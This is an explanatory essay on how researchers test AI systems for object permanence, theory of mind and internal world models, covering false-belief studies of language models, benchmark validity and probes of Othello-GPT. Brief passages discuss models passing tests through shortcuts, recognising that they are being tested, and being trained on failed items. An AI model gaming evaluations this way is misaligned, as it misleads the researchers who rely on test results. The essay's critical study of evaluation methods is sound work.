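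Neither method passed reliably. A-Learning tended to repeat the first sequence of actions that earned a reward, even if it led to the smaller group. With its best settings, it learned to collect both rewards in 8 of 10 runs when nothing moved, but the same settings gave the worst results of any A-Learning version when the position of the extra reward varied. We would expect this if the agent had learned a route rather than how to compare quantities.

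Donnelly and Keedwell reason that a learning agent that fails where the hand-built one passes probably lacks numerosity, since the rays provide enough information. But the hand-built agent did not have to learn. A learning agent that rarely tried the fuller pit might fail even if it could tell two rewards from one, which would make exploration an auxiliary factor. The PPO agents also trained for only 10,000 time steps, compared with 2 million in earlier experiments. Donnelly and Keedwell think more training would only have strengthened the agents' habits, and note that the competition's winning agent was also unreliable on number tasks after 70 million steps.

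The hand-built agent's success also raises a question about what a pass would mean. When one pit held two rewards and the other held three, the agent could not detect all five at once and did not remember those it had already detected. It still chose correctly because the fuller pit kept producing more detections, which pulled it to that side. Donnelly and Keedwell count this as a simple form of numerosity. Under a stricter competency criterion, such as forming a representation of how many rewards each pit contains, an agent could pass the test without meeting the criterion.

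### Strategies that nobody built

Team A's fraudsters used a strategy that psychologists already knew about, and the battery contained tasks that could expose it. If Team B had caught both fraudsters, this would have shown that the test could detect that strategy, but not that it could detect one nobody had thought of. Agents with known abilities can reveal a fault in a test, as the fraudsters did, but no number of them can show that the test is valid for every subject.

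The hand-built agents were probably also easier to describe than real ones. The typical error in the estimate of object permanence, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.13 for the 13 agents whose behaviour depended only on features in Team B's model and 0.28 for all 30 agents. The error could be larger still for a trained agent, which may depend on features that nobody has labelled, such as a shadow or the texture of a wall.

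Burden and colleagues advise researchers to treat uncertain estimates as a warning that they need more tasks or that the model lacks an important ability or bias. This would help with an agent whose results look erratic, but it would not have helped with the fraudsters. Their strategy worked on nearly every task, so the model estimated almost no noise in their results, and its estimates of their object permanence were about as certain as those for the perfect agent.

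A harder check would use agents that learn their own strategies. Researchers could train some agents only on tasks where the ball stays where it disappeared, and others on tasks where it often moves while out of sight. Going to the last place they saw the ball would always work for the first group but not for the second, so a good test should tell the groups apart. Researchers would still have to use new tasks or each agent's internal states to find out what it had learned, because an agent may earn its rewards in a way its trainers did not expect.

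## False-belief tests given to language models

Both fraudsters in the object-permanence study used a strategy that psychologists already knew about. But a language model may have learned any number of strategies from its training text, which probably includes the tests themselves.

A false-belief task tests whether a subject can predict what someone will think or do when that person is wrong about the facts. Apes have taken versions that use videos and barriers, and the results have been weakly positive. Language models can take the written versions that psychologists designed for children, and since 2023 researchers have disagreed about how to interpret the models' answers.

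### Popcorn in a bag marked "chocolate"

Most of the dispute concerns two kinds of story. One is the *unexpected-transfer* task, such as the Sally-Anne task, in which someone moves an object while another person is away. For example, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. When John comes back, he should look for the cat in the basket.

In an *unexpected-contents* task, a container's label does not match its contents. For example, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside, so after reading the label she should believe it contains chocolate.

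Researchers give a language model the story followed by an unfinished sentence, such as "She believes that the bag is full of", and record the probability of each possible next word. They use another unfinished sentence, about what Sam sees when she opens the bag, to check whether the model has followed the story.

### Kosinski's passes and Ullman's alterations

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave 40 false-belief tasks to several models. The first version of OpenAI's GPT-3, from May 2020, solved about 40% of them. A version from January 2022 solved 70%, about as many as six-year-olds do, and its successor GPT-3.5 performed like nine-year-olds. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning language.

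Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took two of these stories and changed each in four small ways. GPT-3.5 had passed both originals, but it gave the old answer to every altered story.

| Change to the story | What the character should think | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate (95%) |
| Sam cannot read | No reason to think chocolate | Chocolate (98%) |
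| A friend has told Sam what is in the bag, and she believes it | Popcorn | Chocolate (97%) |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate (87%) |
| The cat's containers are transparent | Box | First container (94%) |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | Box | Basket (97%) |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | Box | Basket (97%) |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Box | Basket (99%) |

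Other wordings of the question gave less extreme results. When GPT-3.5 completed a sentence about what Sam, delighted with her transparent bag, loves eating, it favoured popcorn by 58% to 36%. Ullman had first reported the opposite, and traced the mistake to an accidental double space in the story. An extra space has nothing to do with what Sam believes, so its effect on the answer is evidence that the method is fragile.

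Ullman argues that a few failures like these should outweigh many successes. A machine that answers 100 simple multiplication questions correctly but cannot multiply 213 by 261 has probably memorised the simple answers, and an average score above 99% would hide this. The argument works if the failures come from the lack of a general method, but an auxiliary factor could also cause them. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-bag story step by step and concluded that models often fail because they do not infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A model could have this gap in common sense about containers and still handle beliefs well.

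Ullman also recommends scepticism as the default hypothesis about models. Bausman and Halina object to treating behaviour-reading as a null hypothesis, and their objection applies here too, because the claim that a model relies on shallow patterns is substantive and needs its own evidence.

*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes Kosinski's reply that Ullman had selected only two of the 40 tasks. Kosinski also revised the whole test. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) describes the new version, in which every false-belief story has three matching stories where the character's belief is true. In the story about Sam and a bag, the matching versions have Sam look inside the bag, give the bag a correct label, or have a cousin tell her what it contains. Each of the four stories also has a reversed version, in which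 "chocolate" and "popcorn" are swapped. A model has to answer two questions about each of the eight stories, and it solves the task only if all 16 answers are right.

This rule gives no credit for the obvious surface heuristic of completing every sentence about Sam's belief with the word on the label. A model that did this, and always identified the bag's contents correctly, would answer 12 of the 16 questions correctly but solve no tasks. It would fail only when Sam has looked inside or heard from her cousin. A model guessing between two words would solve about one task in 65,000.

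GPT-3.5, which had seemed to match nine-year-olds, now solved 20% of the tasks. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, like six-year-olds in earlier studies. The strict rule exaggerates the difference between the two models. If a model's errors were independent, it would need to get about 90% of individual answers right to solve 20% of the tasks, and about 98% to solve 75%. GPT-4's completions also varied more on some controls than on others. When Sam had looked into the bag before reading the label, 11.5% of the completions still had her telling a friend about a bag of chocolate.

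### People fail some of the alterations too

Ullman assumed that anyone with theory of mind would find the altered stories easy. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, as part of a study with 1,907 people. On ordinary false-belief stories, people, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B all scored at or near the maximum, including on new stories the researchers wrote with the same logic. On alterations like Ullman's, the GPT models did poorly, but a separate group of 757 people also failed half of them.

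The altered stories may therefore set a higher standard than Ullman intended. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) point out in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that people still did significantly better than the models. GPT-3.5's near-certainty that Sam is wrong about the contents of a bag she filled herself is still an error, regardless of the human scores.

GPT-3.5 got the maximum score on Strachan and colleagues' false-belief test but solved only 20% of Kosinski's revised tasks. Strachan and colleagues based the score on the false-belief stories alone, while Kosinski gave credit only if the model also recognised when a belief was true.

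Another test in the same study produced both a false negative and a false positive. In one story, Lisa calls Jill's curtains horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them. The subject has to say whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and in every story of this kind the right answer is no. GPT-4 scored lower than people, usually because it replied that the story did not give enough information. When the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know, it answered every question correctly, so its caution about committing itself was an auxiliary factor. LLaMA2-70B scored higher than people on the original questions, with a perfect score in all but one run. But follow-up tests that varied how likely the speaker was to know suggested that the model tended to attribute ignorance to everyone, which would give the right answer to every original question.

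### Rival explanations and what they predict

A language model could pass a false-belief test for at least three reasons. It may have memorised the story and its answer, it may rely on cues in the wording, such as the mention of a label, or it may have a general model of how beliefs lead to actions. These explanations predict different results when the story is changed.

| What produces the answers | New story, same plot | Altered story, belief now true | Same logic, different setting |
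|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised items | About chance | The old answer, now wrong | About chance |
| Word-level cues | Right if the cue is still there | Wrong if the cue is still there | Right only if the same cue appears |
| General model of beliefs and actions | Right | Right, if the model understands the change | Right, with matching answers in both settings |

The first column counts against pure memorisation. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote new stories for Kosinski in August 2021, and the models' training data ended before that September. Strachan and colleagues also wrote new stories. But a model may work out the answer to a question it has never seen from many similar ones, which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses as *approximate retrieval* in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. If so, models should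 succeed on new stories that resemble familiar ones and do worse as the resemblance weakens.

GPT-3.5's errors in the second column are consistent with reliance on word-level cues or approximate retrieval. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) cites a later result that fits the same explanations. Melanie Sclar and colleagues generated stories in which characters enter, leave, talk and move things in varied combinations. On an adversarial sample, which favours stories that models find hard, GPT-4o was right 9% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was right 0% of the time. These are not typical scores, but a general model of beliefs should not fail so badly.

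People may not notice the cues. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, tested how well simple features of the text predict the answers to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. The benchmarks covered subjects such as causal reasoning, spatial reasoning and law, but none was a false-belief test. The researchers trained simple classifiers on features such as how often each word or pair of neighbouring words appeared in a question. These classifiers cannot reason about causes or the law, so any success above chance comes from regularities in how people wrote the questions.

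They measured success with Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for chance:

κ = (accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy)

With two equally common answers, chance accuracy is 50%, so a classifier that is right 60% of the time has a kappa of 0.2, and one that is right 80% of the time has a kappa of 0.6. On 9 of the 19 benchmarks, the best classifier's kappa exceeded 0.2 on questions it had not seen in training. On a few, including one on spatial reasoning, it exceeded 0.6.

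A benchmark's questions can contain cues to their answers without any model using those cues. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore compared 44 language models' scores on questions the classifiers got right with their scores on questions the classifiers got wrong. Models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral AI did somewhat better on the first group. The researchers do not consider this conclusive, because those questions might also be easier for a model that has the ability the benchmark is meant to test. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter would have to change the cue without changing the problem, as Pfungst did with Clever Hans's questioners.

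Kosinski's stories rule out some ways of answering from word patterns alone. Each story mentions "popcorn" and "chocolate" equally often, so counting those words doesn't reveal the answer. Word pairs might still reveal it if every bag had the wrong label, since "with popcorn" would always go with the answer "chocolate". The stories in which the character's belief is true prevent this by making "with popcorn" go with the answer "popcorn" as well.

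Other cues come from what a model has learned about the world. Hu and colleagues imagine a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually there. If the rooms were swapped, a model relying on this cue would still predict the kitchen, which would be wrong.

### Matching people's answers or their computations

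Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "having" theory of mind. One is *behaviour-matching*, or giving the same answers as people. The other is *computation-matching*, or reaching those answers by the same kind of process. Researchers who credit models with theory of mind have mostly relied on the first meaning, while their critics have mostly used altered stories to argue that models don't meet the second, so both can be right. Like the dispute over chimpanzees, this one is about the competency criterion.

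Kosinski argued that we must either accept that models which pass have theory of mind or admit that the tests do not measure it in people. Hu and colleagues reject both options, using the mirror test as an example. In that test, an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection, and touching its own forehead counts as self-recognition. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but that would not show that it recognises itself or that the test is invalid for children. A test's validity depends on which other mechanisms for passing it a subject might plausibly have, and a child does not have the robot's program.

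Some researchers favour testing how a model computes its answers, because no one can list every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible. But if the test requires the model to compute as humans do, a model with a different method would fail by definition, even if that method were general and reliable. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism. A better criterion would specify what any theory of mind, human or not, must do.

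Hu and colleagues also warn that a harder test is not necessarily a purer measure of the ability it targets, because an altered story may also require a model to track more characters or reason about materials. Written stories have a further problem, because readers assume that a writer mentions things for a reason. If a story says that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in a bag, a reader may suspect that she will have to depend on the label, whereas a child who watches a puppet find a clear plastic bag does not wonder whether the puppet can taste the contents.

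### Fruit, films and a causal model

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, propose a criterion that does not require human answers. By their criterion, a subject with a theory of mind should have a coherent, abstract and consistent causal model of how mental states produce behaviour.

One study tested GPT-4o in two imaginary settings. In one, ContainerWorld, a character called Jason stands beside a box, and a basket is about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Jason cannot see inside, but he has beliefs, possibly false, about what each contains, and he likes at least one of the fruits. There are 9 combinations of beliefs, 3 of desires and 9 of actual contents, which makes 243 cases. GPT-4o had to predict which container Jason would open. He should walk to the basket only if he thinks the box holds nothing but fruit he dislikes.

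MovieWorld has the same logic. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or both. The early film corresponds to the near box, and every case in one world has a counterpart in the other.

**Coherence.** The researchers compared GPT-4o's predictions with several sets of rules, some of which left out beliefs, desires or costs. The predictions matched the full set best in both worlds, but the match was weaker in MovieWorld, where a set that ignored beliefs came second.

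If GPT-4o applied one abstract theory in both worlds, its predictions should match across them, but their correlation was only 0.48. GPT-4o also had to infer the mental states behind an action. Its inferences about beliefs matched fairly well across the two worlds (0.78), but its inferences about desires hardly matched (0.18).

Consistency requires GPT-4o's predictions to match its inferences, even if its theory of Jason is mistaken. If it sees Jason open the basket and infers that he dislikes apples, it should predict that he will open the basket given that dislike. GPT-4o did not meet this standard in either world.

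The correlation of 0.48 is less damning than it looks. Under the full set of rules, Jason opens the near box in 85% of cases, so the correlation depends mostly on the few cases where he should not. For example, two lists of yes-or-no predictions that each choose the near option 85% of the time, with a correlation of 0.48, would agree on about 87% of cases, compared with about 75% by chance. Waiting 85 minutes for a film is also a greater sacrifice than walking 50 steps for an orange, so a good theory might predict somewhat different probabilities in the two worlds.

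The consistency failure is harder to dismiss because it occurs within a single world. But Muchovej and colleagues report no human scores on these tasks. Under Hume's Dictum, researchers would have to give people the same questions before treating anything less than near-perfect consistency as a failure.

### Models after GPT-4o

Muchovej and colleagues tested one model, in November 2024. They expect other models to fail too, arguing that language models have difficulty recovering causal structure from statistical regularities. But results on other tests have changed a great deal since then.

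A study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested GPT-5 and GPT-4o for the *curse of knowledge*, the tendency to let one's own knowledge of an object's location affect predictions about someone who doesn't know it. GPT-5 assigned about 100% probability to the container where the character falsely believed the object was, in every condition and at every level of reasoning effort. GPT-4o assigned that container 43% in one condition and about 77% in others.

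*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) examined whether models can bring about beliefs in others by planning and acting. Its reported differences between subjects on false-belief tasks imply success rates of about 80% for GPT-5, 55% for people, 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 34% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model, scored zero. Models of roughly the same generation thus scored both above and below people.

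So the conclusion about GPT-4o does not apply to language models in general. The newer results do not overturn it, because neither study checked whether a model's predictions and inferences were consistent with each other across settings. GPT-5 is also more than a year old and no longer among the strongest models. Running ContainerWorld and MovieWorld on current models, with people for comparison, would test this consistency much more directly than another Sally-Anne story.

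### Subjects that have read about the test

The self-experience test was informative for apes because no ape had watched anyone behind either barrier, and experimenters could be fairly sure of this from the animals' history. They can't be sure of a similar lack of exposure in a language model trained on the proposal for the experiment, the results, and critics' explanations of what each answer would mean. A written version could therefore fail to test a model at all, even if it would be a severe test for a subject without that exposure.

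The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call a wider form of this difficulty the *gaming problem*, which they raised about tests for sentience (the capacity to have feelings). A model trained on human writing can reproduce the behaviour that people treat as a sign of an inner state, whether or not it has that state. It can do this without intending to deceive anyone, because training rewards humanlike text, which includes those signs.

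After a test comes out, developers can add to the problem by updating a model on the examples it failed, without changing its underlying method. Hu and colleagues call this *training away*. They compare it to a multiplication program that stores the right answer to each question it missed. The program's score rises steadily, but it never learns to multiply. Passing all eight of Ullman's altered stories is weak evidence of a general ability in a current model, because the stories have been public since 2023. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend using models that anyone can download, since these stay fixed while researchers write new tests. Such a model can't be trained on the new test later, but it may already have been trained on similar ones.

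Models may also recognise that they are taking a test. A story about a mislabelled bag has few uses outside such tests, so it is probably easy to recognise as a test item.

A language model can pass a false-belief test by recognising the story as a Sally-Anne task and naming the first location, without working out what Sally saw. Such a model would pass the standard story and fail Ullman's versions, as GPT-3.5 did, unless it had learned to recognise those as well.

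### From single scores to networks of tests

These weaknesses are common in AI benchmarks. In Bean and colleagues' November 2025 review, 29 experts found that only 32.4% of benchmarks included a comparison with human scores, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates when comparing results. About 38% reused material from human exams or other existing sources, so models are more likely to have seen the answers. When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a chance-corrected scale on which 1 is perfect agreement.

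Bean and colleagues recommend testing secondary demands separately and adding variations of each question. For the transparent bag, testers would first ask the model whether a person can see what is inside a clear container. If the model fails that question, its answer to the false-belief question is not evidence about theory of mind.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues for a larger change. A *nomological network* is a map of how a capacity should relate to specific tasks and to other capacities. The idea comes from Cronbach and Meehl's original account of construct validity. Freiesleben's procedure has four steps:

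1. Define the capacity by its place in such a network, starting from the best available psychological theory.
2. Build a benchmark for each narrow task in the network, and check that independent benchmarks for the same task agree.
3. Combine the task scores, and test whether they correlate with related capacities and not with unrelated ones.
4. Where the results contradict the network, revise the benchmarks or the network.

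Freiesleben gives the example of reasoning, which should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. For theory of mind, a network might predict that models that do well on false-belief tests also do well at inferring desires from actions, regardless of their arithmetic scores. GPT-4o's uneven inferences about beliefs and desires would then be evidence against a single underlying capacity, although results from one model cannot establish a correlation.

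The fourth step is difficult because a mismatch does not show which side is wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first. Larger models also tend to do better at nearly everything, so two tests may correlate across models only because both reflect size. A developer could also produce the expected pattern in a model that lacks the capacity by training it on every test in the network.

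Denny Borsboom, a psychologist who studies measurement, sets the stricter condition that a test is valid only if the capacity it is meant to measure exists and differences in that capacity cause differences in the scores. The validity criterion is close to this. Freiesleben considers Borsboom's condition too demanding for language models, because research on their internal workings has mostly explained narrow behaviours and rarely isolated anything as broad as reasoning.

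### Outdated beliefs, photographs and variables

Sahin and colleagues looked inside two open models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Gemma-2-27B-it, to find out what produces their answers to false-belief stories. They compared three tasks with the same structure. In the first, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and the truck then moves to Juniper Lane. In the second, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves, and the model must say where the photograph shows it. In the third, a Python program copies a list and then changes the original, while the copy keeps the old value, much as Alice keeps her old belief.

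Each control story removed the mismatch. Alice watched the truck move, the photographer arrived afterwards, or the program created a second name for the same list instead of a copy. The researchers then took one *attention head*, a component that moves information between positions in the text, and replaced its output in one version of a story with its output from the other. If the model's answer changed, that head helped to produce the answer.

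In Qwen, one group of attention heads responded to whether a belief was out of date, and a later group retrieved the answer. The heads in the first group were largely the same for beliefs, photographs and code, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.87. Their signals were also partly interchangeable between tasks. A signal from the photograph task changed answers about Alice's belief 111% as strongly as one from the belief task itself, and a signal from the code task 75% as strongly. Transfer in other directions was weaker, down to 23% from code to photographs.

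Memorised Sally-Anne stories cannot easily explain these results, because a Python list has no characters or plot. The results also give no sign of a mechanism used only for reasoning about minds. In people, by contrast, one brain region responds much more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, although researchers still debate what this means.

Whether the models' method counts as theory of mind depends on the competency criterion. A mark meaning "this record is out of date" is an internal representation that is enough to solve the standard task. Apperly and Butterfill propose a similar minimal system for apes, one that records where someone last saw an object. Understanding a belief might require more, such as tracking whose belief it is.

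The stories could not test this, because each came from one of three templates and had only two possible answers. Sahin and colleagues suggest adding more locations and asking about different characters' beliefs. If Alice last saw the truck on Elm Avenue and Bob last saw it somewhere else, a model could not predict where each of them will look only from the fact that both beliefs are out of date.

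## Board positions inside a game-playing network: when behaviour is not enough

Sahin and colleagues had to look inside two language models to find out how the models answered false-belief questions, because several mechanisms could have produced the same answers. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case of this problem, a machine that could hold an intelligent conversation using only a stored table.

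### Block's machine

In Block's thought experiment, programmers write down every sensible conversation of a fixed length, such as an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, mentions that Block designed the machine to imitate his aunt Bertha. For an hour, nobody could tell it from Bertha by talking to it. Block concluded that the machine would still not be intelligent, because the only intelligence in its replies would be the programmers'.

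If Block is right, behaviour never logically guarantees a capacity, even when every answer to every possible question is correct. Any conversation is equally likely whether Bertha or the lookup table produces it.

The argument leaves open how strong behavioural evidence is for systems that someone could build. Suppose only ten words could sensibly come next at each point in a conversation. A 100-word conversation could then go 10^100 ways, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Block's full table therefore has a prior probability of practically zero for any physical machine, and a likelihood ratio of 1 does not change that probability.

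Smaller tables are possible, and some critics think language models work roughly like one, storing patterns from their training text and reproducing them. As with a table of memorised sums, a good check is to ask a question the table does not contain.

In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a language model 60 examples that paired numerical colour codes with names from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time. They then rotated the whole set, so that every code had a different name but the colours kept their positions relative to one another, and the model scored 36%. With randomly shuffled pairs it scored 13%. The model had probably never seen the rotated pairs, so stored pairs do not explain its score on them.

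A lookup table could also match inputs approximately. Yetman describes a translation program that has stored the French for "kitten" and sorts words by the pairs of letters in them. Given the new word "kitty", it finds the closest match and correctly answers *chaton*. Yetman argues that this is no alternative to representation, because the program compares new words with stored representations of old ones. That seems correct, but the program represents spelling, and it would also translate "kite" as *chaton*. Researchers therefore need to find out what a system represents, and a few correct answers to new questions may not reveal that.

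### A network that never saw a board

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 grid. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of the discs already on the board, which keep changing.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from the earlier ones. Its input was only the names of squares, such as E3 or C5, treated as 60 unrelated words. The input did not include the rules, the colours of the discs or which squares were next to each other. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games.

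On new games, the first version's top predicted move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

The network might have memorised the games, so Li and colleagues trained a new one on 20 million games, none of which began with C5, one of Othello's four possible opening moves. This left out a quarter of all possible games. The new network's error rate on games it had not seen was still only 0.02%.

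Memorised lists of moves cannot explain this result. But different orders of moves can lead to the same position, so training may have included some of the test positions, reached in a different order. A large set of rules linking earlier moves directly to later ones might also work in new games without representing the board. The test does not favour a board representation over such rules.

### Reading the board with a probe

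Researchers can easily work out the true position from a list of moves and look for it in the network. Li and colleagues used *probes*, small classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity. Each probe used the activity partway through a game to classify a given square as black, white or empty. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time.

They tried two kinds of probe. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of the network's activity, while their nonlinear probe had an extra layer of processing. The table shows the lowest error rate at any layer of each network.

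| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is a control for the possibility that the probe computes the board itself. The moves determine the position, so a powerful enough probe could compute the board from any record of them, and even an untrained network keeps some record. But the nonlinear probe did hardly better than the linear one on the untrained network, so its success with the trained networks probably came from something they had learned. An error rate of 1.7% means about one wrong square on a board of 64, and 9.4% means about six.

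Even an accurate probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the city's streets and the ink available at the factory that printed it, though people navigate using only the information about the streets. Similarly, Othello-GPT's activity might carry information about the board as a by-product, while something else produces its predictions.

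A probe may also pick up the wrong feature. Yetman describes how Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activity. The probes did well until they were tested on negated versions of the statements, where some did worse than chance. They had apparently picked up a feature that correlated with truth in the training statements but not in others.

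A probe's failure to find a representation is also weak evidence of its absence. Li and colleagues inferred from their linear probes' poor results that any board representation had no simple linear form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The highest linear-probe accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%.

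A linear probe can detect perfectly whether a disc belongs to the player about to move and still fail to detect the disc's colour. Let *m* be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black exactly when *m* × *t* = +1. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and no weighted sum of *m* and *t* has the same sign as their product in all four cases. The earlier probes produced a false negative because the researchers were looking for colours, while the network encoded whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

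### Changing the board

To find out whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues made an *intervention*, a deliberate change to an internal state to see whether behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. They stopped Othello-GPT partway through a prediction, adjusted its activity until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black, and then let the network finish. They had to repeat the change at each later layer, because the network otherwise partly restored the original position from activity they had not changed.

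They compared the predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. If there were five such moves, for example, they took the network's top five and counted as errors the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it left out. Over 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had stayed the same. Another 1,000 cases used altered positions that no legal game can reach, and the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59.

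When the researchers changed the information about the board inside the network, its predictions fitted the altered board almost perfectly, even for boards that could not have appeared in any training game. The change should have made no difference if the network had not used this information, and should have made predictions worse for both the original and altered boards if it had merely damaged the network.

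The network predicted moves for a position that did not exist, so its internal board can misrepresent the game. Philosophers generally require that a representation be capable of being wrong.

Nanda and colleagues made the same kind of change more simply. They took the direction in the network's activity that their linear probe associated with "mine" and added it at each layer:

new activity = old activity + α × direction

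The number α sets the size of the change. The average was 0.10 errors after changing a disc's owner and 0.02 after erasing a disc. Li and colleagues' method had searched for any change that would satisfy the probe, which might have altered other things as well. Adding one fixed direction makes that less likely.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they all learned the board's layout and represented it with very similar internal features. The original Othello result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one network. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the chess program Leela represents the best future moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations.

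Interventions also work in models trained on ordinary text. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes how, when writing a rhyming couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku had internal features for possible rhyme words before it began the second line. When researchers suppressed the planned word or replaced it with another, the second line changed.

### A board built from many small rules

A person can follow a game of Othello by updating the board after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT cannot update the board this way, because a game may last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers in which to carry out successive steps.

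Researchers who traced the network's individual units in 2024 found many rules that each applied to a small part of the board. One unit followed roughly this rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then the discs on B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent. The rule did not apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The unit also fired by mistake in some positions, and other units corrected the result in later layers. The researchers could not rule out that the network had also learned a more compact method, but their best guess was that it had learned only a collection of heuristics like these.

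This explanation is compatible with the idea that the network represents the board. The small rules work out who owns each square, and other parts of the network use the resulting board position. A rival explanation would need rules that go from earlier moves to legal moves without representing the board. The interventions count against that rival as a complete explanation, but they do not show how the network works out the position.

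Near the end of a game, Othello-GPT seems to use a shortcut. From about the 30th move, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal moves by then, so a simpler rule may be enough. But changing the network's internal board in late positions still changed its predictions correctly, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network apparently uses both the board and a shortcut.

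It would be mechanistic chauvinism to dismiss the network's success because it tracks the board with hundreds of local rules and a person does not. Gilestro's *The Mimicry Trap* treats such dismissals as a warning sign when critics make them regardless of the evidence. The local rules matter if they make the network fail in situations where a more general method would succeed.

### Legal turns on an impossible map

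Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, looked for such failures and argue that correct next steps are poor evidence that a network has learned the structure of its world. In one example, players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, any given column is full in only about one position in 1,000. A program that chooses columns at random, with no information about the board, would therefore almost always make a legal move.

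In the main experiment, transformers were trained on lists of directions for taxi trips in Manhattan, such as "north, east, east", each preceded by a starting point and a destination. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under varying traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets. All three nearly always predicted a legal turn.

The researchers then tested whether each network treated the same situation consistently. Two trips that reach the same corner by different routes, on the way to the same destination, should allow the same continuations. A score of 1 means the network always met this condition. They also added detours, replacing some of the network's chosen turns with random legal ones, and checked whether it still reached the destination by a valid route.

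| Training routes | Probe reads current corner | Same-place score | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 10% of turns | Detours at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, varying traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

A probe could usually identify the taxi's current corner from the first network, but most of the network's routes failed after a few unexpected turns. The taxi's location is not much help in planning a route without a usable map of the streets from there.

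Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each network's directions implied. Even the random-walk network's map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. Occasional errors do not explain this, because the researchers got a map much closer to the real Manhattan when they added errors to correct directions at the same rate as the network made them.

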